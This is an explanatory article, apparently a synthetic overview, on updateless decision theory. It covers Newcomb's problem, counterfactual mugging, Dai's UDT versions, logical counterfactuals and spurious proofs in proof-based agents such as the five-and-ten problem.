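# Updateless decision theory: what an agent's decision is taken to affect

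## Newcomb's problem, updateless choice and the question of dependence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent ranks whole policies instead of single actions. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation, for example one action for seeing heads and another for seeing tails. The agent calculates each policy's expected payoff using its prior beliefs, the ones it held before it observed anything. It then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff and takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Much of the later work has also appeared in forum posts and technical reports, along with some philosophy papers.

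To score a policy, the agent also needs a *dependence relation*, a rule that pairs each option with an outcome or with probabilities of outcomes. People don't notice this rule in everyday choices, such as between an umbrella and a raincoat, because they know well enough what follows from each option. The rule is harder to specify when something else in the world has already predicted what the agent will do.

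### Two meanings of "if"

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), 99% of the predictor's past forecasts were correct.

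Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause and holds fixed whatever they do not cause. The agent's choice cannot reach back and fill the box, so a CDT agent assigns some probability p to the box being full and uses the same p for both acts:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected payoff conditional on performing them. Given that the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full; given that it two-boxes, 1% likely:

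- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that this makes Newcomb's problem less exotic than it looks. An employer guessing whether an applicant is trustworthy does better than chance, which is enough to create the same kind of problem when the stakes are high enough.

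The payoffs in the two calculations are the same. Everitt and his co-authors isolate the difference in one factor. Let a be the act, s the hidden state of the world (here, whether the box is full), e the outcome and u(e) its payoff. Each theory picks the act with the largest sum over s and e:

- EDT: P(e | s, a) × P(s | a) × u(e)
- CDT: P(e | s, a) × P(s) × u(e)

Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent treats its act as evidence about the hidden state. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the expected payoff as E(U | A = a) for EDT and E(U(a)) for CDT, where U(a) is the payoff the agent would get if an outside intervention set its act to a. The same contrast appears in English between "If I take one box, it is full", which is about what one should believe on learning of the act, and "If I were to take one box, it would be full", which is about what the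 act would bring about. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with tracing the dispute to this distinction in 1978.

Two-boxers argue that the money is either already in the box or not, so taking the second box adds $1,000 either way. One-boxers answer that people who take one box end up rich. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, and Sjölander still finds no consensus in 2026.

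Earning more money in Newcomb's problem would not by itself vindicate EDT, because conditioning on the agent's own action leads to bad choices in other problems. Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe a world with a parasite that makes its hosts both fond of cats and ill. An agent is offered a kitten to pet. Petting it is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but people who pet kittens are more often infected, so an EDT agent that takes the correlation at face value refuses. That looks like a mistake, since refusing does nothing to cure an infection. A CDT agent pets the kitten because it considers only what petting causes.

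CDT also has a problem case, the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two players, who know they are identical deterministic programs, each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) work through the causal reasoning in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A CDT agent assigns a probability p to its twin's cooperating and holds p fixed, since neither choice causes the other. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1. But the calculation for cooperating gives weight to an impossible outcome, in which identical programs with identical inputs act differently. An EDT agent compares only the two possible outcomes, 2 each from mutual cooperation and 1 each from mutual defection, and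 cooperates. Many decision theorists, including Gibbard, Harper and David Lewis, have nonetheless held that defecting against one's copy is rational.

### Choosing from before the coin toss

None of this yet involves updatelessness. The standard illustration of that is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Wei Dai's version the agent starts with $100. A reliable and honest predictor, by custom named Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for the $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the prediction is accurate, the final balances are:

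| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by prior beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates on what it sees gives tails a probability of zero. Paying would leave it with 0 and refusing with 100, so it refuses. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way. An updateless agent chooses using the last column, so it pays.

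The case for paying is that an agent offered a binding contract before the toss would sign it, and an agent that acts as it would have wished to bind itself gets the same result without a contract. The case against is that the agent loses $100 and gets nothing in return. Nesov strengthened this objection by stipulating that the deal is unique and that Omega never comes back.

Ranking by prior beliefs also makes the choice of policy depend heavily on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival to Omega that gives $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of them, the rival with probability q. Being a payer then has an expected gain of $4,950(1 − q), and being a refuser $10,000q, so paying is the better policy only while q is below about 0.33. Omega's appearance does not change this calculation for an updateless agent. This bothered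 some people in the discussion, and their concern is fair, because the theory requires an agent to use its prior but does not specify which prior it should have.

The value of 5,050 also depends on the assumption that Omega's prediction varies with the agent's policy. Another agent might also evaluate from before the toss but regard Omega's prediction as independent of its own decision, perhaps because Omega scanned it last week. If r is the probability that Omega predicts payment, this agent values paying at half of 0 plus half of (100 + 10,000r), which is 50 + 5,000r. It values refusing at half of 100 plus half of (100 + 10,000r), which is 100 + 5,000r, so refusing is better by 50 whatever r is.

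This agent is as updateless as the one that pays, because it also ignores how the coin landed. The two agents differ in what they take to depend on the decision, which the instruction to evaluate from the prior does not specify.

### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to distinguish these two matters, which people often treat as one under the name "updateless decision theory". In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The researchers add a node for the agent's decision rule (its policy), separate from the node for the act that the rule produces, and then sort decision theories along two axes.

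One way decision theories differ is in the standpoint from which they evaluate choices. An *updateful* theory evaluates acts, conditioning on what the agent has observed, whereas an *updateless* theory evaluates decision rules, or policies, without conditioning on that observation. Both differences matter, because an agent that selects a policy while still conditioning on its observation will nearly always behave as if it had selected an act.

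The other axis is the dependence relation. An *evidential* theory conditions on the option under evaluation. A *causal* theory intervenes on it: it sets the node to a value by hand, cuts the arrows coming in, and traces the effects through a graph of physical causes. A *functional* theory also intervenes, but in a graph where a change to the agent's algorithm changes every process that runs the same algorithm. The label comes from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. Two standpoints and three relations make six theories:

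| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful functional | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

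In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second one if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. All three updateful theories lead to two-boxing, because an agent that can already see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice. The predictor therefore usually leaves the second box empty for such agents, and their expected winnings are $11,000. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full and takes the $1,000 when it is empty can expect $990,010. Every updateless theory in the table achieves this higher figure, whatever its dependence relation.

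An updateless CDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but defects against its twin, as the last column shows. It one-boxes because the predictor in these graphs responds to the agent's decision rule, which makes the prediction causally downstream of that rule. The twin's decision rule is not downstream of the agent's. Both rules come from the same source code, a common cause, so intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. Dropping the observation cannot help the agent because this game has no observation. MacDermott and his co-authors note that the same holds for the twin version of any game in which each player makes a single unconditional move.

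Even the favourable verdicts for updateless CDT depend on when the predictor got its information. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that costs the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he releases it only if he is confident the agent will pay, and an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. But the copy was made long ago, and nothing the agent does now, including adopting a policy, has any causal effect on it. An updateless CDT agent therefore treats the threat as independent of its policy, and pays because paying costs less than the virus. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, besides selecting a policy, a UDT agent should suppose a change in what its algorithm outputs wherever that algorithm runs, and not merely in what its own hardware does.

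The table cannot separate the evidential and functional relations once both are updateless, because their rows match in all three columns. MacDermott and his colleagues suspect that the two differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion, an older relative of the kitten case. They are unsure how to classify Wei Dai's own theory. They report that he meant it to be evidential, but they prefer to read its notion of dependence as an intervention on a logical variable, and they add that neither UDT nor functional decision theory has a formal definition that would settle the matter. Fourteen years after Dai proposed UDT, careful readers could therefore agree that it was updateless and still disagree about its dependence relation.

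### When the supposition is impossible

The disagreement gets sharper once the agent and its world are both computer programs. Suppose that agent() is a deterministic program with no inputs, and that the world is another deterministic program that contains it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then takes a few lines:

```
world():
    if agent() == "one box":  box = 1000000
    else:                     box = 0
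    if agent() == "one box":  return box
    else:                     return box + 1000
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Suppose agent() returns "two boxes". Then world() returns 1,000, which is a mathematical fact like 7 × 8 = 56. To tell whether it has chosen well, the agent must work out what world() would return if agent() returned "one box". Replacing the answer at both calls gives 1,000,000. Replacing it only at the second call, as a causal reasoner would, gives 0, because the agent takes only the empty box and gives up the $1,000. The code does not determine which replacement is right, because as written it never produces either result.

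A claim of this kind, about what would hold if a fixed program gave an output it does not in fact give, is a *logical counterfactual*. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "If I had struck the match, it would have lit", describes a way the world could have gone, but no possible world contains this same program returning something else, just as none has 7 × 8 equal to 54. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. Conditional probability fails because it divides by the probability of the condition, which gives 0/0 when the agent is certain it will not give that output. Ordinary logical implication fails because it counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. If agent() does not return one box, then "if agent() returns one box, the payoff is zero" and "if agent() returns one box, the payoff is a billion"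 are both true. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed.

Several of the proposed dependence relations rest on formal proof. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. (An inconsistent one proves everything.) It is *sound* if whatever it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Since numbers can encode programs, PA can also express statements such as "agent() returns one box", and for any program that halts it can prove what the program returns.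 ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. A larger system may prove it, and Platonic Realms' *Gödel's Theorems* gives the example of set theory proving that arithmetic is consistent. A reasoner working inside a consistent system of this kind also cannot affirm that the system is sound, a limitation that Weaver (2013) discusses in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Löb's theorem, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains in plain terms, makes this limitation precise by showing that PA proves "if PA proves p, then p" only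 when it also proves p.

PA can prove what agent() returns, but the agent may not have found the proof. Similarly, someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the trillionth digit of pi. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reasoner who met that standard and knew its own source code would already know its own action. A real agent does not know its action while it is deliberating, so it can treat both outputs as possible. But it still needs a dependence relation, some way to get from supposing that it returns a given output to a payoff, and ignorance of the output does not supply one. Wei Dai wrote that no agent is logically omniscient, called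 the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem, and assumed for the time being that the agent had a subroutine for it.

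## How the original theory finds what depends on a decision

Dai described which facts vary with a decision but left open how an agent would work them out. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is an algorithm with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. It can't decide what to return by running S, because the question is what S should be. So Dai asks what the consequences would be if S, on input X, returned Y instead of some other string Z.

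Some consequences of choosing Y over Z are easy to trace. Any program that calls S with input X gets Y back, and one can follow how getting Y instead of Z changes the rest of that program's run. Dai calls these the *computational consequences* of the choice.

A more general class, *logical consequences*, includes effects on programs that never call S. Suppose a program calls a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S when it gets the same input. The choice of output for S then also affects how that program runs. The choice can also have an effect when S′ is less closely related to S, for example when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. A prediction can therefore depend on the agent's choice even if the predictor doesn't contain a copy of the agent, as long as the predictor computes something that the agent's output constrains.

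### From outputs to expected utility

Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. Since an agent is usually unsure which program that is, its designer gives it a list of programs P1, P2, … to care about. The designer also supplies a utility function U over lists of execution histories E1, E2, …, where each history is a record of how the corresponding program runs. When the agent receives X, it goes through three steps:

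1. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the lists of execution histories.
2. It calculates the expected utility of Y, which is the sum of P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …) over all the lists.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each history. The weights serve as prior probabilities of worlds. The agent never revises them in response to X, and doesn't need to, because it can ignore any program that neither calls S with X nor otherwise depends on S's output for X. Such a program adds the same amount to the score of every Y.

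Dai checks that the theory reproduces ordinary Bayesian prediction where it should. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and gives a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its answer after two reds affects the score only in orderings of the balls that start with two reds. In these, three of the remaining eight balls are red, so the answer with the best average score is 3/8. An agent that had updated on the two draws would give the same answer.

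Counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 on heads and pays $10,000 on tails to an agent it predicts would have paid, puts more strain on the proposal. In Dai's program for it, the heads branch calls S directly, so the agent can read off its balance for either answer. The tails branch calls a function named Omega_Predict, whose code Dai does not show. Let a be the probability that this function returns "pay" on the supposition that S pays, and b the same probability on the supposition that S refuses. The expected balances are:

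- paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

The agent pays if a − b is greater than 0.01. Dai says only that the difference must be sufficiently large, and one percentage point is small. But an agent that regards Omega's prediction as already settled has a equal to b, so it refuses. The value of a − b has to come from the distribution P_Y, because neither the fairness of the coin nor the utility function determines it.

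### The mathematical intuition subroutine

Dai assigns the job of producing P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the proposal with this component as an explicit function M. For an input X, an output Y and a list of histories E, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. The expected utility of an output is then

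EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The formalism requires M's values to be non-negative and to add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y. McAllister does not formalize how M arrives at its values or how much of the programs' source code it can inspect.

Those conditions exclude very little. In Newcomb's problem, if M gives a full box the same probability for either choice, it reproduces the causal calculation and the agent two-boxes. If M gives a full box probability 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, it reproduces the evidential calculation and the agent one-boxes. Both functions meet the definition, so both agents are running the algorithm. Dai's remarks about logical consequences favour the second function, since they imply that M should give no weight to histories in which S and a subroutine known to be equivalent return different outputs. However, this constraint applies only once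 M has detected the equivalence.

It is hard in general to recognise which parts of a world program depend on the agent's decision. A commenter on Dai's post cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes a given function. The commenter proposed that the world program mark its predictions as calls to an "oracle", so that the agent would know where to substitute each possible choice. Another participant objected that an AI has to judge other programs anyway, by methods that are sometimes wrong, and therefore needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. Besides, an AI that met Omega in real life would find no such marks, and a person who adds them may already have solved most of the problem for the AI. Dai conceded in the same discussion that his proposal had "huge gaps". He had little idea how to treat logical uncertainty systematically,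 or whether maximising expected utility made sense there.

Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this missing piece in that thread. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI for a single prisoner's dilemma, where neither AI can see the other's code. Suppose a is now the probability that the other AI cooperates supposing that this one does, and b is the probability that it cooperates supposing that this one defects. With the payoffs from the twin version, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b, so an agent should cooperate only if a − b is greater than ½.

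Yudkowsky thought Dai was overlooking a source of dependence. When Dai predicted that nearly every designer would choose defection, Yudkowsky argued, he was already guessing the output of their reasoning and treating it as correlated with his own. Dai replied that his choice was correlated only with those of designers who reasoned much as he did. If such designers were rare, his choice would barely change how often other AIs cooperated, and whoever built a defector would do better. They agreed that an agent should weigh logical consequences, but they had no way to agree on a − b. Dai wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation.

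### Choosing a whole mapping

In February 2010 Dai found a case that his algorithm gets wrong even though it involves no outside predictor. Omega copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

The original algorithm, now called UDT 1.0, evaluates each possible output separately for the input it has received. When copy 1 evaluates returning A on input 1, the result depends on what copy 2 would then do. If M treats the copies as matching, copy 2 returns whatever copy 1 returns, so both options score 0 and the agent misses the available $10. If M instead treats them as opposites, both options score 10 and copy 1 has to break the tie, say in favour of A. Copy 2 reasons and breaks its tie in the same way, so it also returns A and both end up with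 nothing.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Output on label 1 | Output on label 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows tie. But this calculation makes no use of the label, so both copies carry it out identically and settle on the same row, say the third. Only then does each copy look up its own label, and they return A and B. In McAllister's notation, with f for a mapping, the agent maximises

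EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

and then returns f(X) for the best f. This is the version of the theory that ranks policies in the full sense.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives a second example of the same failure. Someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that sees the opposite result makes a different choice. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent assigns prior probability q to the simulation picking $10, and does not think its own choice affects this. Then the expected payoff is 10q dollars for choosing $10 and 20(1 − q) dollars for choosing $20. If q is above two thirds, the agent chooses $10, and so does its simulation, as the agent expected. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole mappings from coin results to choices, and always chooses $20.

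UDT 1.0 can still succeed with the labelled copies, however. Suppose M is certain, when the input is 1, that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 returns, and certain, when the input is 2, that copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 returns. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both beliefs are true. Dai had assumed instead that the other copy's output varies with this one's, either matching it or being its opposite. But nobody has explained how a mathematical intuition would come to hold these two beliefs. UDT 1.1 needs no such explanation, because f specifies what S returns on every input, so M no longer has to estimate how one output of S bears on another.

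That removes only part of what M had to supply. A mapping specifies what S returns wherever a program calls S, but not what Omega_Predict returns, or what is returned by a subroutine that someone else wrote and that happens to give the same outputs as S. The agent still has to infer how those outputs are connected to S's.

### Control without a control variable

Vladimir Nesov took up that inference later the same year in *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010). In a control problem, the outcome is usually given as a function of some variable, and the solver finds the variable's best value. Nesov argues that a decision problem should not come in this form. He starts with a Newcomb program, world(), much like the one given earlier, in which agent() returns 1 for one box and 2 for both. This program has no inputs. Its calls to agent() are not a variable either, because replacing them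 with the code of agent(), which also has no inputs, leaves nothing to vary.

His next two programs hide the predictor:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2:  box2 = 0
    else:              box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:   return box1 + box2
    else:              return box2

world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2:  box2 = 0
    else:              box2 = 1000000
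    if action == 2:    return box1 + box2
    else:              return box2
```

Here agent2() is the predictor's program. The agent knows that agent2() gives the same output as agent(), though their code may look completely different. world3 also has an explicit parameter for the agent's action. Passing in agent(), as world3(agent()), gives world2() back, so the two are the same problem, and in both the prediction matters as much as the action. A solver will be tempted to overlook this and treat the parameter as the agent's only influence. Action 1 would then yield box2 and action 2 would yield box2 + 1,000, so taking both boxes would look better by $1,000 whatever the second box contains.

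Nesov calls this temptation *explicit dependence bias*. He advises plugging in all the parameters, forgetting where they were plugged in, and working out every dependence from the definitions of the agent and the world. One commenter asked why the agent shouldn't just substitute each candidate action for its own call, run the world and choose the action with the best result. Nesov replied that in world2() this substitution replaces the act but leaves agent2() unchanged. He added that the act itself could be a call to some agent3(), equivalent to agent() but written differently. The world program would then contain no calls to agent(), so a search for them would find nothing that the agent could affect.

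Nesov holds that an agent can control a program even though the program's code already fixes its output, because the agent usually can't work out that output before it decides. It usually can't work out whether agent() returns 1 either, but it can make that statement true by returning 1, and further statements about the world may follow. In world2(), if agent() returns 1, agent2() does too, the second box is full and the world returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the world returns 1,000. Nesov calls this *ambient control* because the agent affects its environment through any pattern whose properties follow from statements about its decision, wherever that pattern is.

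All this covers where an agent should look for dependence, but not how. Nesov notes that Dai's scheme left the module for inferring logical consequences unspecified. Nesov took a working method from Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the forum, whose agent searches for proofs about what follows from each action.

### Rewriting the same world

Even without a method of inference, Nesov's programs provide a test that some methods fail. A rule that substitutes each action at the visible calls to agent() recommends one-boxing in world(), where both calls are visible, and two-boxing in world2(), where only one is. world2() differs from world() only in replacing a subroutine with an equivalent one, so the rule's recommendation depends on a detail of programming style, which is a good reason to reject the rule. Dai's formula cannot exclude it, because the formula accepts any normalised M.

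The test can't be that every exchange of equals must leave the answer alone, though. Suppose that agent() in fact returns 2. Then agent2() returns 2 as well, and one may replace the call to agent2() in world2() with the number 2. The first conditional now always gives an empty box:

```
world_fixed():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0
    if agent() == 2:   return box1 + box2
    else:              return box2
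```

This program returns 1,000, as world2() does. But supposing that agent() returns 1 leads to 1,000,000 in world2() and to 0 here. Nesov's argument requires that the consequences of a choice stay the same when agent2() is replaced with agent() but change when it is replaced with 2, even though both replacements have the same value as the original. Repeating the second kind of replacement reduces the whole program to "return 1000", which no choice affects.

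In this example agent() never one-boxes, so the claim that world_fixed() would pay a one-boxer nothing is a logical counterfactual. The theory was meant to determine which logical counterfactuals are true, so a defender can't assume this one in order to dismiss world_fixed() as a different problem. The same difficulty arises in Dai's program for counterfactual mugging. He wrote the tails branch as a call to Omega_Predict, with S as one of its arguments. Someone who thought of Omega as consulting last week's scan might have written a fixed record of the prediction there instead, and an agent that reasoned from that program as written would refuse to pay. Dai listed logical uncertainty and the faithful translation of preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program as separate open problems, but here the choice of translation decides the answer to the first.

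Dai's list of programs helps somewhat, because an agent can give weight to more than one version. With weight w on world2() and 1 − w on world_fixed(), one-boxing is worth 1,000,000w and two-boxing is worth 1,000 in both programs, so the agent should one-box if w is above 0.001. Dai also suggested that the agent care about all mathematical structures by default, so the designer would not have to choose a version. Weighting the programs deals with uncertainty about which one describes the world, but it assumes that the agent already knows how to connect agent2() with its own choice inside world2().

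Nesov's account suggests telling the two replacements apart by what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can know that agent2() and agent() return the same value without knowing what that value is, and from that alone it infers that a full box goes with one-boxing. If it has also worked out that agent2() returns 2, it can conclude that it will take both boxes, so supposing that it takes one contradicts something it knows. On this view, what depends on a decision varies with the facts the agent has already derived, so a faster reasoner may find that less depends on its decision than a slower one facing the same program. Neither Dai nor Nesov specified which facts an agent should have derived before it chooses. A later version called UDT 2 addresses this gap by having the agent choose its policy before it reasons further.

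## Dependence as provable implication

Slepnev's agent uses formal proof for the step that Dai left to an unspecified subroutine. A() is the agent's program, and U() is the world program, which calls A() and returns a payoff. The agent associates payoff u with action a if it proves "A()=a implies U()=u" in a fixed formal system S, such as PA. Since A() returns only one action, any implication about another action has a false premise and is automatically true, so it is not obvious that these implications can guide a choice.

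### Searching for proofs

Slepnev described the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It can read the source code of both programs, its own included, and it works in three steps:

1. It searches through all proofs in S up to a fixed maximum length and collects every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()=u".
2. It picks the theorem with the largest u.
3. It returns the action a in that theorem.

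In the Newcomb program, A() returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. Short proofs that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and that A()=2 implies U()=1,000 follow from the text of U() alone. The agent finds them, returns 1 and gets the million. In Nesov's second version, where the prediction comes from a different program A2(), the agent also needs a proof that A2() and A() return the same value, and with that proof it one-boxes again.

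Because the agent returns 1, "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" has a false premise. "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000" is true for the same reason, and a proof of it would make the agent take both boxes. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* spelled out why the agent finds no such proof if S is consistent. Let x be the action the agent returns and y the other one. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for y, S would also prove that A() does not return y, since U() returns only one number. From that, S would prove "A()=y implies U()=u" for every u, including values larger than anything provable for x. The agent would then have returned y, and it didn't. Two payoffs for x are impossible too, because S would then prove that A() does not return x, and S can also prove that it does by tracing the program's run. So each action has one provable payoff, the one that follows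 from the text of U(). (The length limit has to leave room for the extra steps.)

The agent can't apply this argument to itself, because the argument assumes that S is consistent, which S cannot prove. If the agent could apply it, it would prove that it will not two-box, and from that it could prove any payoff for two-boxing.

The theorem that the agent acts on must be true in every respect that matters, because the agent makes its premise true by acting. Acting does not test the theorems about the other actions in this way. Another commenter illustrated the problem by replacing the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. Suppose U() returns 1,000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and the function gives 99% to both "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5, and both statements are true, the first because its premise is false.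 Rewarding Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine for accuracy would therefore not be enough to make it useful. Slepnev's agent avoids this particular problem because it needs proofs, and a statement can be true without the agent being able to prove it before it acts.

### The five-and-ten problem

The argument for one payoff per action works only if the agent compares every theorem it finds. If S refuted an action, the agent would also find theorems that assign that action enormous payoffs, and would take it. An agent that settles for one payoff per action lacks this safeguard and can fail on a problem much easier than Newcomb's.

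In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and U() returns the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, with enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

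The reason is *Löb's theorem*, by which PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" only when it also proves P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved "if PA proves P, then P" without proving P, then PA with "not P" as an extra axiom would be consistent. It would also prove that PA does not prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

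For an agent that acts on proofs, Löb's theorem is a dangerous shortcut. To prove P, it is enough to prove that P would be true if it were provable, and this is easy when the agent would respond to a proof of P by making P true. Let P be "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof with x greater than y, so it returns 5.
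3. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. A() does not return 10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. This is a *spurious proof*, a valid proof that an action leads to some payoff, where the claim is true only because the agent does not take the action. Further thought won't correct the error, since every step is valid. A little doubt about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble when it reasons about the case where it does.

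They also admit that the example is slightly rigged, since a proof can only move this agent towards the $5. A more natural agent would search for proofs from shortest to longest and take whichever action the first ones supported. It would take the $10 here, because the proofs that each bill pays its face value are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they get barely any longer when the world program becomes harder to predict.

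Slepnev gave a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), crediting Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT. The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program, Q, instead of searching for proofs itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. Action 1 gives a payoff of 5, and any other action gives 10. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 the payoff is 5, and if it does not the payoff is at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X.

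If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5, which makes both halves of X true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10, even though the proof it checked is valid.

This can also happen without a malicious designer. Suppose the program runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better must now cover that computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can skip it and stays about the same length. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, the same spurious proof would lead to the right action, so good results don't show that an agent reasoned well.

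Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that acts once it has proved that some action secures a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, needs only one theorem. That theorem is about the action it takes, so its premise is true. A maximiser also needs theorems about the actions it will reject, and their premises will be false. An agent that doesn't maximise can still have the problem. For example, it might take the $10 by default and switch only if it proves that another action is better. It can still prove that taking the $10 would yield a payoff of 1 and switch to the $5, which makes the implication true because its premise is now false.

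### Playing chicken with the universe

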